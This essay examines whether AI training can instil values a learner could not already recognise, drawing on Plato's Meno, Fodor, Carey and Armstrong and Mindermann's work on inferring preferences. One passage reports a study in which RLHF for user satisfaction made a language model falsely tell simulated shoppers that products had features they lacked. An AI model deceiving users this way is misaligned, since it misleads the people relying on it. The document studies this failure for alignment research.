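# Can a learner acquire values it could not already recognize? The bootstrapping objection in AI alignment

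## The objection and its four versions

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Nobody has written human values out as a program, so most practical work relies on training. People or other models give a system examples of good conduct or score its conduct, and a training procedure adjusts the system to match the examples or earn higher scores. According to the bootstrapping objection, a learner must already grasp a concept or value to learn it from examples. If that is right, training can bring out values a system already has but cannot give it new ones.

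The objection bears on the value learning problem. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, described this as the challenge of building AI systems that first learn human values and then act on them, and credited it to Daniel Dewey and Nate Soares. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built to maximize reward will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed agents that could learn any initially unknown utility function (a scoring of outcomes by how good they are), provided that their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asked how a machine could reliably learn what to value, and examined learning from labelled examples in particular. The difficulty starts with Dewey's proviso, because somebody has to know what counts as evidence for the value before the learning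 begins.

Call the system in training the learner, and call the person or model that supplies its labels, examples or rewards the supervisor. To recognize a value is to tell cases that fit it from cases that do not, better than chance. The objection then runs:

1. To learn a value from examples, the learner must pick out the rule that the examples illustrate from the many rules that fit them.
2. It can pick out the right rule only if it can already recognize the value.
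3. A learner that can already recognize a value already has that value.
4. Therefore no learner acquires from examples a value that it did not already have.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 2 assumes that the learner does all the recognizing, although in most training the supervisor does much of it. Premise 3 equates recognizing a value with holding it, but a competent con artist can tell a misleading statement from a fair one better than most people can without valuing honesty.

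### Meno's paradox

The oldest form of the argument is in Plato's *Meno*, written in about 385 BCE. Socrates and Meno, a young aristocrat, try to define virtue, and Meno's three attempts fail. Meno then asks how Socrates will search for virtue when he does not know at all what it is, what he will propose as the answer, and how he will recognize the answer if he finds it. Socrates recasts these questions as the dilemma that nobody searches for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to search for.

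Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, separates the difficulty of proposing a correct answer from the difficulty of recognizing one. Meno could go on producing definitions indefinitely (virtue is putting on a hat, virtue is clapping your hands), but he could produce a correct one only by luck. Even then, he might not recognize it. People who have lost their keys know what keys are, so they can tell when they have found them. But someone who knows only that he is looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could pick the thing up without knowing he had found it. On Ebrey's reading, the search for a definition of virtue resembles the second case, because the searcher lacks the very knowledge that would confirm the answer.

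Socrates replies that the dilemma is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*, he points to states between complete knowledge and pure ignorance: things a person has forgotten but can recall, and true beliefs a person holds but has not drawn out. He leads an uneducated slave through a geometry problem to show that the correct answer was implicit in what the slave already believed. This defends the possibility of inquiry, but it also suits the bootstrapping objection rather well, since the lesson brings out something that was in the slave from the start.

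Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a reply that assumes less. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recount his dispute with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who took the paradox to show that even seeing a problem requires unspoken foreknowledge of its solution. Simon answered in 1976 that an inquirer needs only a way to produce candidate answers and a test that picks out a correct one, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. AlphaProof, an AI system for mathematics, works this way. A learned network proposes steps, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects the result. Chuma and colleagues object that the unspoken knowledge has merely moved into the network's weights, but they grant that such systems prove open conjectures.

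Something still has to supply the test and the generator. A proof checker is an exact test for mathematics, but no such program exists for honesty or kindness. Even with a test, a learner might never generate a good candidate for it to accept.

The learner itself may not need the test. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) connects Meno's question to a theory of learning that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. Gold's learner sees a sequence of examples and revises its guess about the rule behind them. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on a correct rule, even if it never has grounds to say that it has done so. This is a direct counterexample to premise 2 if "recognize" there means that the learner must certify its own success. The result requires a suitable starting point, however, and *Flood and Harvest* concedes that the paradox holds if the learner has no prior acquaintance with the target.

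### What training changes

Most of the evidence on the objection comes from large language models. Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) briefly describes how developers make them. In pretraining, a neural network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction error over a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text in many voices, including honest and dishonest ones.

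Developers then usually fine-tune the pretrained model. In fine-tuning on examples, they train the model to predict good responses to a set of instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a supervisor or an automatic scorer assigns each one a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded responses more likely. When the reward derives from people's preferences between responses, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lin stresses that fine-tuning and RLHF alter the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills. They do not add a removable filter to a neutral model, so their mechanics do not limit them to revealing what pretraining left behind.

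A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can represent. *Complexity and intelligence* defends a modified version of Plato's view: a given machine cannot learn an arbitrary rule, and learning by example consists in selecting a rule from the set that the machine's architecture allows. But a learner may be able to represent a rule without yet being able to apply it. Some setting of a network's weights may capture the distinction between fair and misleading statements, for example, but while its weights are still random the network will sort actual statements no better than chance.

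Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. Soares retells a parable about a program meant to find tanks hidden among trees. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without on a sunny one, and the program learned to detect brightness. Both rules were in its hypothesis space and fitted the photographs, but its inductive bias favoured the wrong one.

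### One value, four objections

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model not to mislead people with literally true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls misleading people this way "paltering" and gives the example of an assistant that tells a customer, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", but leaves out the high risks. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. This aim is a good test case because a model could learn the simpler rule "state no falsehoods", do well on most examples of honesty, and still leave out the fund's risks.

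In the **conceptual version**, the learner cannot form the correct hypothesis about what the value is unless it already has the relevant concept. A model with no notion of a false impression could study thousands of labelled fund descriptions and still consider only rules about their length or vocabulary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known argument of this kind, about concepts in general.

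The **criterion version** of the objection is that nobody can tell whether a learner has learned the right value without a standard that already contains that value. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) states the formal analogue: nobody can verify that a set of examples is enough to teach a concept without already knowing the concept. For example, a machine that has correctly predicted every decimal of pi so far might still get the next one wrong.

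This version can hold even when the conceptual one fails. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) distinguishes acquiring a concept from identifying it as the intended target, and a learner can make progress on either without the other. A model might have the concept of a misleading omission and still take the labels on the fund descriptions to mean "always mention risk".

Individual raters are unreliable supervisors of paltering, but their majority verdict still carries a signal. Liang and colleagues ran two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, in which people judged whether AI responses contained paltering or other kinds of empty and evasive talk. The participants' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet a language model acting as judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and every time when at least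 80% of the participants agreed.

**The production version.** Reward can strengthen only behaviour that the learner already sometimes produces. If the model never mentions the fund's risks unprompted, the supervisor never has a candid description to reward. This is Meno's worry about proposing, except that the learner can produce a candid answer by chance, without knowing that it is good, as long as the supervisor notices it.

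**The motivational version.** Understanding a value will not lead a learner to act on it unless the learner already cares about that value or about something that leads to it. The standard illustration, from Soares, is that people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Likewise, he argues, a machine could work out what its makers intended without being compelled to do it. How far this gap between knowing and caring exists in trained models is a separate dispute.

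Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives a stricter argument behind this version, which he traces to Aristotle and Hume. A final goal is one that a system seeks for its own sake. To learn such a goal, the system must adjust it by some measure of success. But then the system was pursuing that measure all along, and the supposedly final goal was only a means to it. Petersen notes that even Dewey's value-learning agent fits this pattern because it weighs candidate utility functions against a fixed criterion and changes only its beliefs about which one is correct. He answers that a final goal can start out abstract and become specific. For example, an agent whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope learns something substantial as it works out what the envelope contains.

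Petersen's argument assumes that the measure of success is inside the learner, but when a language model is fine-tuned, that measure comes from the supervisor's labels or rewards. The update changes the model's weights whether or not the change serves a goal the model already had. One could decline to call this learning, as Petersen does when a blow to the head happens to improve someone's thinking. But the model's dispositions still change, and that is what matters for safety.

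Liang and colleagues measured such a change, in the unwanted direction. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLHF for user satisfaction, in simulated shopping scenarios. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that the feature was there in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after it. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These were false or unsupported claims rather than paltering. The researchers concluded from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the facts that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Ordinary training had changed the model's disposition to report the truth more than its ability to recognize it. A defender of the production version can fairly point out that the model already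 made the false claim about one time in nine before the training, so reward had existing behavior to reinforce.

| Version | Whose recognition is at issue | The question for the fund example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The learner's | Can the model form the idea of a true statement that misleads? |
| Criterion | The supervisor's | Can raters tell a misleading description from a fair one? |
| Production | The supervisor's; the learner need only produce the behaviour | Does the model ever mention the risks without a prompt, so that a rater can reward it? |
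| Motivational | Neither's; the objection grants that the learner recognizes the value | Does a model that can spot a misleading description refrain from writing one? |

Each version of the objection needs its own answer. Better raters would not help a model that never mentions the risks. If a model mentions them whenever a rater might be reading, every version has been answered except the motivational one.

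### Eliciting, teaching and instilling

Suppose training appears to work. Before training, the model gave customers a fair picture of the fund 20% of the time, and afterwards it does so 90% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Several quite different changes could explain the improvement.

Training may have elicited the behaviour, which means it brought out, with little new information, a latent competence or disposition, one the model already had but did not show by default. Perhaps the base model wrote scrupulous descriptions whenever the surrounding text suggested a careful adviser, and training made that adviser the default. Or training may have taught the model a competence it lacked. In that case, the model could not tell which omissions mislead a customer until it was trained on the examples. Training may also have instilled a disposition, a stable tendency to act on the value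 across situations without being asked. In that case, the model could have passed a quiz on misleading omissions from the start, but it had no tendency to avoid them in any setting until it was trained.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why test scores do not separate eliciting from teaching. A latent capability may look exactly like an absent one in the model's default behaviour, so both processes can start from the same performance, and both can improve accuracy with more data. The paper proposes measuring how many bits of generalizable information the model absorbs from its training labels, a quantity called excess description length. Instilling a disposition is even harder to detect with a test, because testing usually means asking for the behaviour, and a disposition is supposed to operate when nobody asks.

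Someone who holds the bootstrapping objection can therefore accept the rise from 20% to 90% and attribute all of it to elicitation. To answer them, an experiment has to establish what the model could recognize, and what it tended to do, before training.

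## Whether a concept can be learned from examples

If the conceptual version of the objection is right, a model that recognizes a value after training must have had the concept all along, and no experiment is needed to settle whether it learned the concept from examples. Jerry Fodor defended the general form of this claim from the 1970s to the 2000s and accepted its odd consequences. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that his arguments imply that nearly every concept with its own word is innate, including CARBURETOR. Their example for readers is *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which players jump onto a pivoting pole, swing across a canal and try to land as far away as they can. Most readers seem to pick up a new concept from that description, though Fodor's account implies that they cannot have learned it.

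### Fodor's circle

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the argument in steps that come down to these:

1. To learn a concept C by testing hypotheses, a learner must consider a hypothesis about what it is to be C, which experience can then confirm.
2. Anyone who considers such a hypothesis is able to think of things as C.
3. Anyone who is able to think of things as C already has C.
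4. So the learner had C before the testing began, and did not learn it by testing.

In the fund example, the model has to consider the hypothesis "the bad descriptions create false impressions". According to Fodor, this means it already has the idea of a false impression, and it can learn from the labels only that the supervisor has this idea in mind.

The argument also needs the premise that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. Fodor held that learning a concept, unlike acquiring one from a knock on the head, must connect what the learner acquires with the evidence for it. In Rule and Piantadosi's example, someone who acquired the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan would not have learned it. Fodor could see no way to make this connection except by forming hypotheses and checking them against experience.

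Fodor's 1975 version of the argument applied only to primitive concepts, which have no simpler concepts as parts. A learner who lacks a primitive concept has no other concepts with which to state the hypothesis. To conclude that people do not learn most of their concepts, Fodor also needed the premise that most concepts are primitive, and much of the debate over the next thirty years was about that premise.

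Fodor dropped his exception for concepts with parts at a symposium whose transcript is the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). His example was BACHELOR, which means an unmarried man and has about as clear a definition as any concept. To learn it, a child must confirm the hypothesis that BACHELOR is the concept of an unmarried man, and so must think about the property of being one. But Fodor said that anyone who can think about that property already has the concept BACHELOR, so having parts doesn't make a concept any easier to learn.

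This revised argument depends on the claim that thinking about C is enough for having C. Fodor contrasted that claim with a view he attributed to nearly all English-speaking psychologists and philosophers of the previous century, that having a concept is a skill, typically the skill of sorting the things that fall under it from the things that do not. He thought sorting was only a sign of having the concept. Recognizing a value is also a sorting skill, and an experimenter can measure it in a network. If a network sorts misleading descriptions from fair ones at chance before training and accurately afterwards, the training has been useful to its developer, whether or not Fodor would call it learning.

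Fodor allowed that experience might trigger an unlearned concept, much as a gosling imprints on the first moving thing it sees. He therefore did not infer that unlearned concepts are innate.

### Reaching a thought by luck

Deigan accepts that concept learning is hypothesis testing and that being able to think of things as C is enough for having C. He rejects step 2, which infers that a learner who considers a hypothesis has the ability to think it. A terrible golfer whose ball bounces off a tree and into the hole has hit a hole-in-one without having the ability to hit one. Likewise, a student who draws ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 did not have the ability to draw that ball. A learner that reaches a hypothesis by similar luck may consider it without yet having the ability to think it, and Fodor's argument then gives no reason to think the learner has the concept.

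Many computational models of human learning search for hypotheses at random. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, one family of such methods, the learner holds one hypothesis at a time, changes it at random, and compares how well the old and new versions predict the data. It adopts the new version if that version predicts better, and sometimes even if it predicts worse, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

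Here is a small invented case. A learner can detect four features of a fund description: whether it contains a false statement, praises past returns, mentions the risks, or runs to more than 100 words. It can join features with "and", "or" and "not". Its current rule is that a description misleads if it contains a false statement. A supervisor has labelled ten descriptions:

| Description | Number | Label | Current rule | New rule |
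|---|---|---|---|---|
| False; no praise, no risks | 3 | Misleading | Right | Right |
| True; praises returns, omits risks | 3 | Misleading | Wrong | Right |
| True; praises returns, mentions risks | 2 | Fair | Right | Right |
| True; no praise, no risks | 2 | Fair | Right | Right |

The learner now adds a random clause of the form "or (this and that)" to its rule, filling each slot with one of the four features or its negation. Of the 64 ways to fill the two slots, two produce "or it praises past returns and does not mention the risks", so about one attempt in 32 gives the new rule. The new rule gets all ten descriptions right, up from seven with the old one.

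If the learner assumes that the supervisor mislabels one description in ten, each additional label that a rule predicts correctly makes the full set nine times more probable under that rule. The new rule gets three more right than the old one, so the ten labels are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times more probable under it. Even if the learner initially considers the longer rule 20 times less likely, it ends up considering it about 36 times more likely. Before drawing this rule by chance, the learner had four features and three connectives, but nothing that represented praise that leaves out the risks. It kept the rule because the rule fit the labels better.

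One might object that testing the new rule is systematic work, so the learner must be able to think the rule by the time it runs the test. Deigan replies that the golfer can sink a putt when his ball lands by luck a foot from the hole, but he still lacks the ability to play that hole in one under par. Similarly, the learner can test a rule it found by chance, although it would probably fail to find the rule again after losing it. It gains the ability to think the rule only when its search settles on that rule.

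A reliable search gives a learner the ability to arrive at a concept, but Fodor's argument needs the learner to be able to think with the concept already. Someone who could learn Finnish in five years cannot speak it today. This distinction is a reply to the objection that little luck is involved. At one chance in 32, a learner that makes a thousand attempts is all but certain to hit on the clause, so perhaps it could think of the rule from the start and was merely slow. (With 200 features instead of four, the chance falls to one in 80,000.) Deigan allows that a special technical sense of "ability" might rescue Fodor's argument, but he doubts that it would be strong enough to imply having a concept.

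The invented learner only recombines features that it could already detect, so it answers the argument from BACHELOR but not the 1975 argument about primitive concepts. Deigan's main example goes further. It comes from Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum's 2012 model of how children work out theories of magnetism. A child has divided objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. The child then finds objects that magnets attract but that do not attract one another. The model builds theories from a grammar that lets it add a new term without defining it, and the laws that contain the term then fix its meaning. A theory with a third class of objects predicts the child's observations better, so the model keeps the new term.

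Ullman and his co-authors conceded that Fodor was still right in one sense, because the grammar made every such theory accessible from the start. Deigan thinks they conceded too much.

### How children learn number words

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, denies the premise that Deigan grants. She argues that much concept learning is not hypothesis testing, and her main evidence is how children learn to count. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) reports that infants can track up to about three individual objects and roughly compare larger quantities. Early language adds words such as "a" and "some", but none of these resources can represent exactly seven.

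Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at objects, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They first work out what "one" means. Seven to nine months later they work out "two", then "three", then "four". A child at the "two" stage cannot produce a set of five when asked, and fails quite different tasks at the same point. Children understand how counting represents number only after a year and a half or two years of this.

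On Carey's account, the last step is an analogy. The child notices that the word that ends a count of three things is also the word for three things. The child lines up the order of words in the list with the order of sets that each contain one more object than the last. From then on, the next word on the list means one more. "Five", "six" and "seven" had been placeholders that the child could recite in order but not interpret, and they now refer to exact numbers. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* she admits that nobody can pull herself up by her own bootstraps, but keeps the name partly because many people have argued that this kind of learning is impossible.

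Carey's best evidence that a new concept can be learned without confirming examples comes from a parrot. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey 2014) describes an experiment that she and Irene Pepperberg conducted with Alex, an African grey who already used the words "one" to "six" for sets of objects. Pepperberg taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, then taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Nobody showed him which quantities the new numerals stood for. The first time the experimenters asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he gave his word for seven. When they asked him which colour of blocks numbered seven, or eight, he answered correctly 11 times out of 12. His training was equally consistent with "seven" meaning any number above six, so he had inferred more than his lessons strictly supported.

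The philosopher Georges Rey thinks Carey has explained less than she claims. In *Innate and Learned* (2014), he argues that an analogy helps only someone who understands it, and that a child who selects "one more" from the endless generalizations that fit a few small sets must already be able to express it. In his view, bootstrapping might bring a concept into use, but the mind could already express it. Carey agrees that a child needs both orderings before aligning them, but replies that the child builds them during the long process before the analogy. She adds that noticing the difference between two and three requires only subtraction on small sets, not the general principle that every number has a successor.

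*Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2006) raises a sharper difficulty with imaginary twins, Fran and Jan. Both can recite the numbers to nine, both know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and both conclude that the next word in the list means one more. Fran goes on to learn "ten" and "eleven". Jan's parent teaches her to start again after nine, so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven. Jan follows the generalization as strictly as Fran does, since she says the next word whenever someone adds a cookie, but her system contains only ten numbers, which repeat. Rips and colleagues conclude that the inference gives a child the natural numbers only if she also learns, in some other way, how the list continues. They distinguish this from the ordinary problem that many hypotheses fit the same data, because neither twin knows of any continuation she could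 choose when she makes the inference.

By 2014 Carey was making a narrower claim about the inference. She wrote that it gives children exact meanings for a finite list of about ten words, and that they learn later, through further episodes of the same kind, that numbers never end. This makes the twins' case much weaker, because Fran and Jan had each learned an exact meaning for "seven" before their lessons diverged. It also means that no single inference accounts for the concept of number.

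Rips and Hespos (2011), in *Rebooting the bootstrap argument*, raise a more general puzzle. If some computable process leads from the child's old concepts to the new ones, why doesn't it translate the new concepts into the old? Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, answers that bootstrapping constructs a new language rather than translating into an existing one. She seems to be right. A training run is a computable process that can turn a random network into a strong chess player, but it doesn't follow that the random network could express chess strategy.

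In *Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?* (2017), the philosopher Jacob Beck responded to critics who said that Carey left it unclear how bootstrapping works and that the process is circular. He offered a more detailed interpretation that he thinks avoids the circularity. On this interpretation, constraints on how a learner uses a symbol that has no meaning yet, some in the mind and some outside it, can give the symbol a new role in thought and therefore a new content. For example, a child learning to count must say "seven" after "six", and must say one word per object, long before she knows what "seven" means.

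### Representable and represented

Rey's case against Carey depends on distinguishing the concepts a child possesses from those that are manifest. A manifest concept is available for thinking now, while a possessed concept is one that could become manifest. Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". Even someone who believes that the mind starts almost blank will agree that people were capable of having the concepts they end up with.

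If a learner already has every concept it could represent, Fodor's conclusion is true but empty, as the invented learner shows. Four yes-or-no features define 16 kinds of fund description, and "and", "or" and "not" are enough to state all 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, ways of dividing those kinds into misleading and fair. The learner could represent any of these rules, but it represents only the one it currently holds. If it has every rule it could represent, it had the rule about praise without risks before it saw any labels, but it also had 65,535 others, including the rule that a description is misleading only if it is long, true and frank about the risks. A learner with no preference among these rules still needs 16 bits of information to find the supervisor's rule, which means one reliable label for each kind of description.

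The bootstrapping objection becomes harmless in the same way. If an untrained network already has the concept of honesty because some setting of its weights would capture it, it also has every mistaken concept of honesty that its weights could encode, so its developer still has as much work to do to teach it the right one.

Deigan makes the related point that a person who can produce legal sequences of chess moves does not store a representation of each one in advance. Fodor came close to the distinction in 1981. Rule and Piantadosi recount that he suggested a complex concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and then become available to reasoning, memory and perception once the evidence had confirmed it. He was willing to count that as acquiring a concept.

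The set of concepts a learner can represent also does not determine which ones it learns. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a simulated learner that stores useful combinations of ideas and reuses them as building blocks. Given the same evidence in a different order, it learns systematically different concepts, even though it can in principle represent the same ones. Similarly, Rule and Piantadosi doubt that people can gain expressive power in theory, but argue that learned combinations are a real gain in practice because memory and time are limited. They also propose replacing the yes-or-no question of whether someone has a concept with a measure based on information.

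### Which premise gradient descent rejects

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error on some examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. It does not look like hypothesis testing, because it does not propose rules in words or symbols or choose between rival rules.

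A single artificial neuron trained on the ten fund descriptions can show this. The neuron adds up a weight for each feature that is present, plus a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the description is misleading. With the weights and constant set to zero, it gives every description a probability of 0.5, so it sorts no better than chance. In a common form of the training procedure, each example changes the weights of the features it contains by an amount proportional to its label (1 for misleading, 0 for fair) minus the neuron's output. The three false descriptions push the weight on falsehood up by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units. Praise occurs in three misleading descriptions and two fair ones, which push its weight up by 1.5 and down by 1, a net rise of 0.5. Only two descriptions mention the risks, both of them fair, so the weight on that feature falls by 1. After enough small steps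 of this kind, the neuron sorts all ten descriptions correctly, even though "praise without risks" was never a candidate at any stage.

On the natural reading, gradient descent is a counterexample to the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. Carey describes another in young indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars and learn where north is by registering the point around which the night sky turns. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. A bunting can learn any of many points as north, but it does not choose among them, and none of them exists in its mind before it has watched the sky.

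Fodor could reply that a process without hypotheses is not learning, only a complicated knock on the head. But the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues in *The Origins of Concepts* (2008) that acquiring a new representation counts as learning when processes sensitive to evidence control the acquisition. The neuron meets this condition. If the supervisor had reversed all ten labels, each of those first changes would have had the same size but the opposite sign, whereas the effects of a knock on the head would not depend on the labels.

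On a looser reading, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis and every update is a test. Rule and Piantadosi describe Fodor's position in these terms, saying that a network's structure fixes in advance which settings are possible and that training only moves among them. The premise about hypothesis testing then holds, but steps 2 and 3, which lead from considering a hypothesis to already having the concept, fail. The neuron's final setting was possible from the start, but the neuron could not use it to sort anything until training produced it.

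Part of Fodor's argument, that the right rule has to be in the learner's hypothesis space, holds on either reading. Without its input for whether a description mentions the risks, the neuron could not distinguish the three misleading descriptions that praise returns from the two fair ones that do, and no amount of training could bring it below two mistakes in ten. A large network computes its own features in its earlier layers, and training adjusts those layers too, but the network's structure and inputs still limit what it can learn to represent.

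The learner also needs an inductive bias. If it has no preference among the 65,536 rules, reliable labels for 15 of the 16 kinds of description still leave two rules, which label the sixteenth kind differently, and it has no reason to choose either. A bias towards short rules might select one, possibly the wrong one, because examples alone do not determine which value the supervisor means. But having a hypothesis space and a bias is much less than having a concept. The neuron had both when all its weights were zero and it could not tell a misleading description from a fair one.

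## Why examples alone do not settle which value is meant

Suppose a developer has two ways of training a model to describe funds honestly and wants to keep the better one. To compare them, the developer needs a measure of how well each model has learned honesty, and that measure has to distinguish honest descriptions from misleading ones. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, made this point about human values in general. He wrote that nobody quite knows how to program the idea that a method "performs well" at learning human values without already referring to some notion of human values. This is the criterion version of the bootstrapping objection.

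Steiner saw two possible solutions. A theory of people as approximate agents, who pursue their goals imperfectly, might let us define good performance without knowing what the goals are. Or a machine might learn its model of people and its standard for judging that model at the same time. One reply to Steiner was that a method only needs to find real patterns in the world. But even if human values are among those patterns, something still has to identify them as the ones to pursue.

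### Separating wants from mistakes

A theory of approximate agents has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, usually assumes that people act optimally apart from random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could infer if it did not know how rational a person was.

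Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. All the person's good sense and biases are in the planner. A pair fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the machine's favor, that it already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

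Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. One such planner ignores its input and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Take an adviser who describes a fund to customers and can either mention the risks or omit them. She always omits them. Leaving aside ties and how strongly she feels, she has two possible preferences, and there are four possible planners:

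| Planner | If she prefers to mention the risks | If she prefers to omit them |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she prefers | Mentions | **Omits** |
| Does the opposite of what she prefers | **Omits** | Mentions |
| Always mentions the risks | Mentions | Mentions |
| Always omits the risks | **Omits** | **Omits** |

Four of the eight combinations produce the behaviour the machine observed, two in each column. If the machine began by treating all eight as equally likely, it gave even odds on her preference both before and after the observation. Watching her in more situations would not help such a machine, because for each preference she might have, the same number of planners would lead to whatever it saw.

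The ignorance matters once the machine has to act for her. Suppose her preferred kind of description is worth 1 to her and the other kind −1. If the machine picks the wrong kind, she ends up 2 points worse off. If it tosses a coin, she is 1 point worse off on average, whichever kind she prefers. That is half the largest possible loss, which matches a general bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work. Whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

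### Why simpler explanations do not help

The obvious response is that some of these explanations are silly. Nobody believes that the adviser reliably does the opposite of what she wants, and scientists routinely discard contrived hypotheses in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they identify three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

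- The person wants nothing, and follows her policy regardless.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and always takes the action with the highest immediate score.
- The person wants to avoid exactly the actions she performs, and always takes the action with the lowest score.

These pairs are all short. Start with the shortest program for any pair that fits, sensible or not. A few more instructions apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more repackage the policy as one of the degenerate pairs. So no degenerate pair can be much longer than the shortest pair there is. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. In a perverse one, a single symbol could stand for the correct pair.)

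The same trick also gives every sensible account a counterpart with the opposite values. If we reverse all the scores in the reward function and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it is given, the two changes cancel and the predicted behavior stays the same. Perhaps the adviser wants her customers to understand the risks but forgets about them when a sale is close. In another account of almost exactly the same length, she wants to keep customers ignorant and her planner reverses everything she wants. A machine that adopted the values in that second account would work against her on everything she cares about.

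Changing the measure of simplicity does not remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs still rank as simple if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the pair in which the person wants nothing, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the other two degenerate pairs.

They also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account has to state the size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, and even within one person over time.

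A critic could give that conjecture little weight because it shows only that the reasonable account is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might use the person's actual wants and biases. Similar reasoning would seem to prove that simplicity cannot find the laws of physics, since one could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it does not rule out the evil twin, which is about as short as the true account even if the true account is the shortest.

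The comparison with physics also fails because the theories have different uses. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if a rival to general relativity makes identical predictions, physicists can use either one. Two accounts of what the adviser wants can also make identical predictions. But the reason to work out someone's preferences is to satisfy them, as *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* observes, and the two accounts require opposite actions for that. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that psychology has a similar problem, because almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that divides the agent into different parts, and no evidence can distinguish the two.

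Looking inside a person might show which value she is acting on, but only if we can tell what her internal states represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong hand at poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are high or when they are low. A brain has no variable names to read, and even in a program this method works only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

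### What has to come from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs beliefs it cannot get from observation alone, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. People must already have them, since they constantly judge what others want and their judgments often agree.

The adviser's case suggests that supplying such an assumption does not amount to supplying the value. If it did, the criterion version would be right in its strongest form. Suppose the machine starts out 70% confident that the adviser does what she prefers, gives each of the other three planners 10%, and considers her equally likely to prefer mentioning the risks or omitting them. Seeing her omit the risks makes it 80% confident that she prefers to omit them, and seeing her mention them would have made it 80%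 confident of the opposite. The assumption is the same in both cases and has no content about funds or risks, so the difference in what the machine learns comes entirely from her behaviour.

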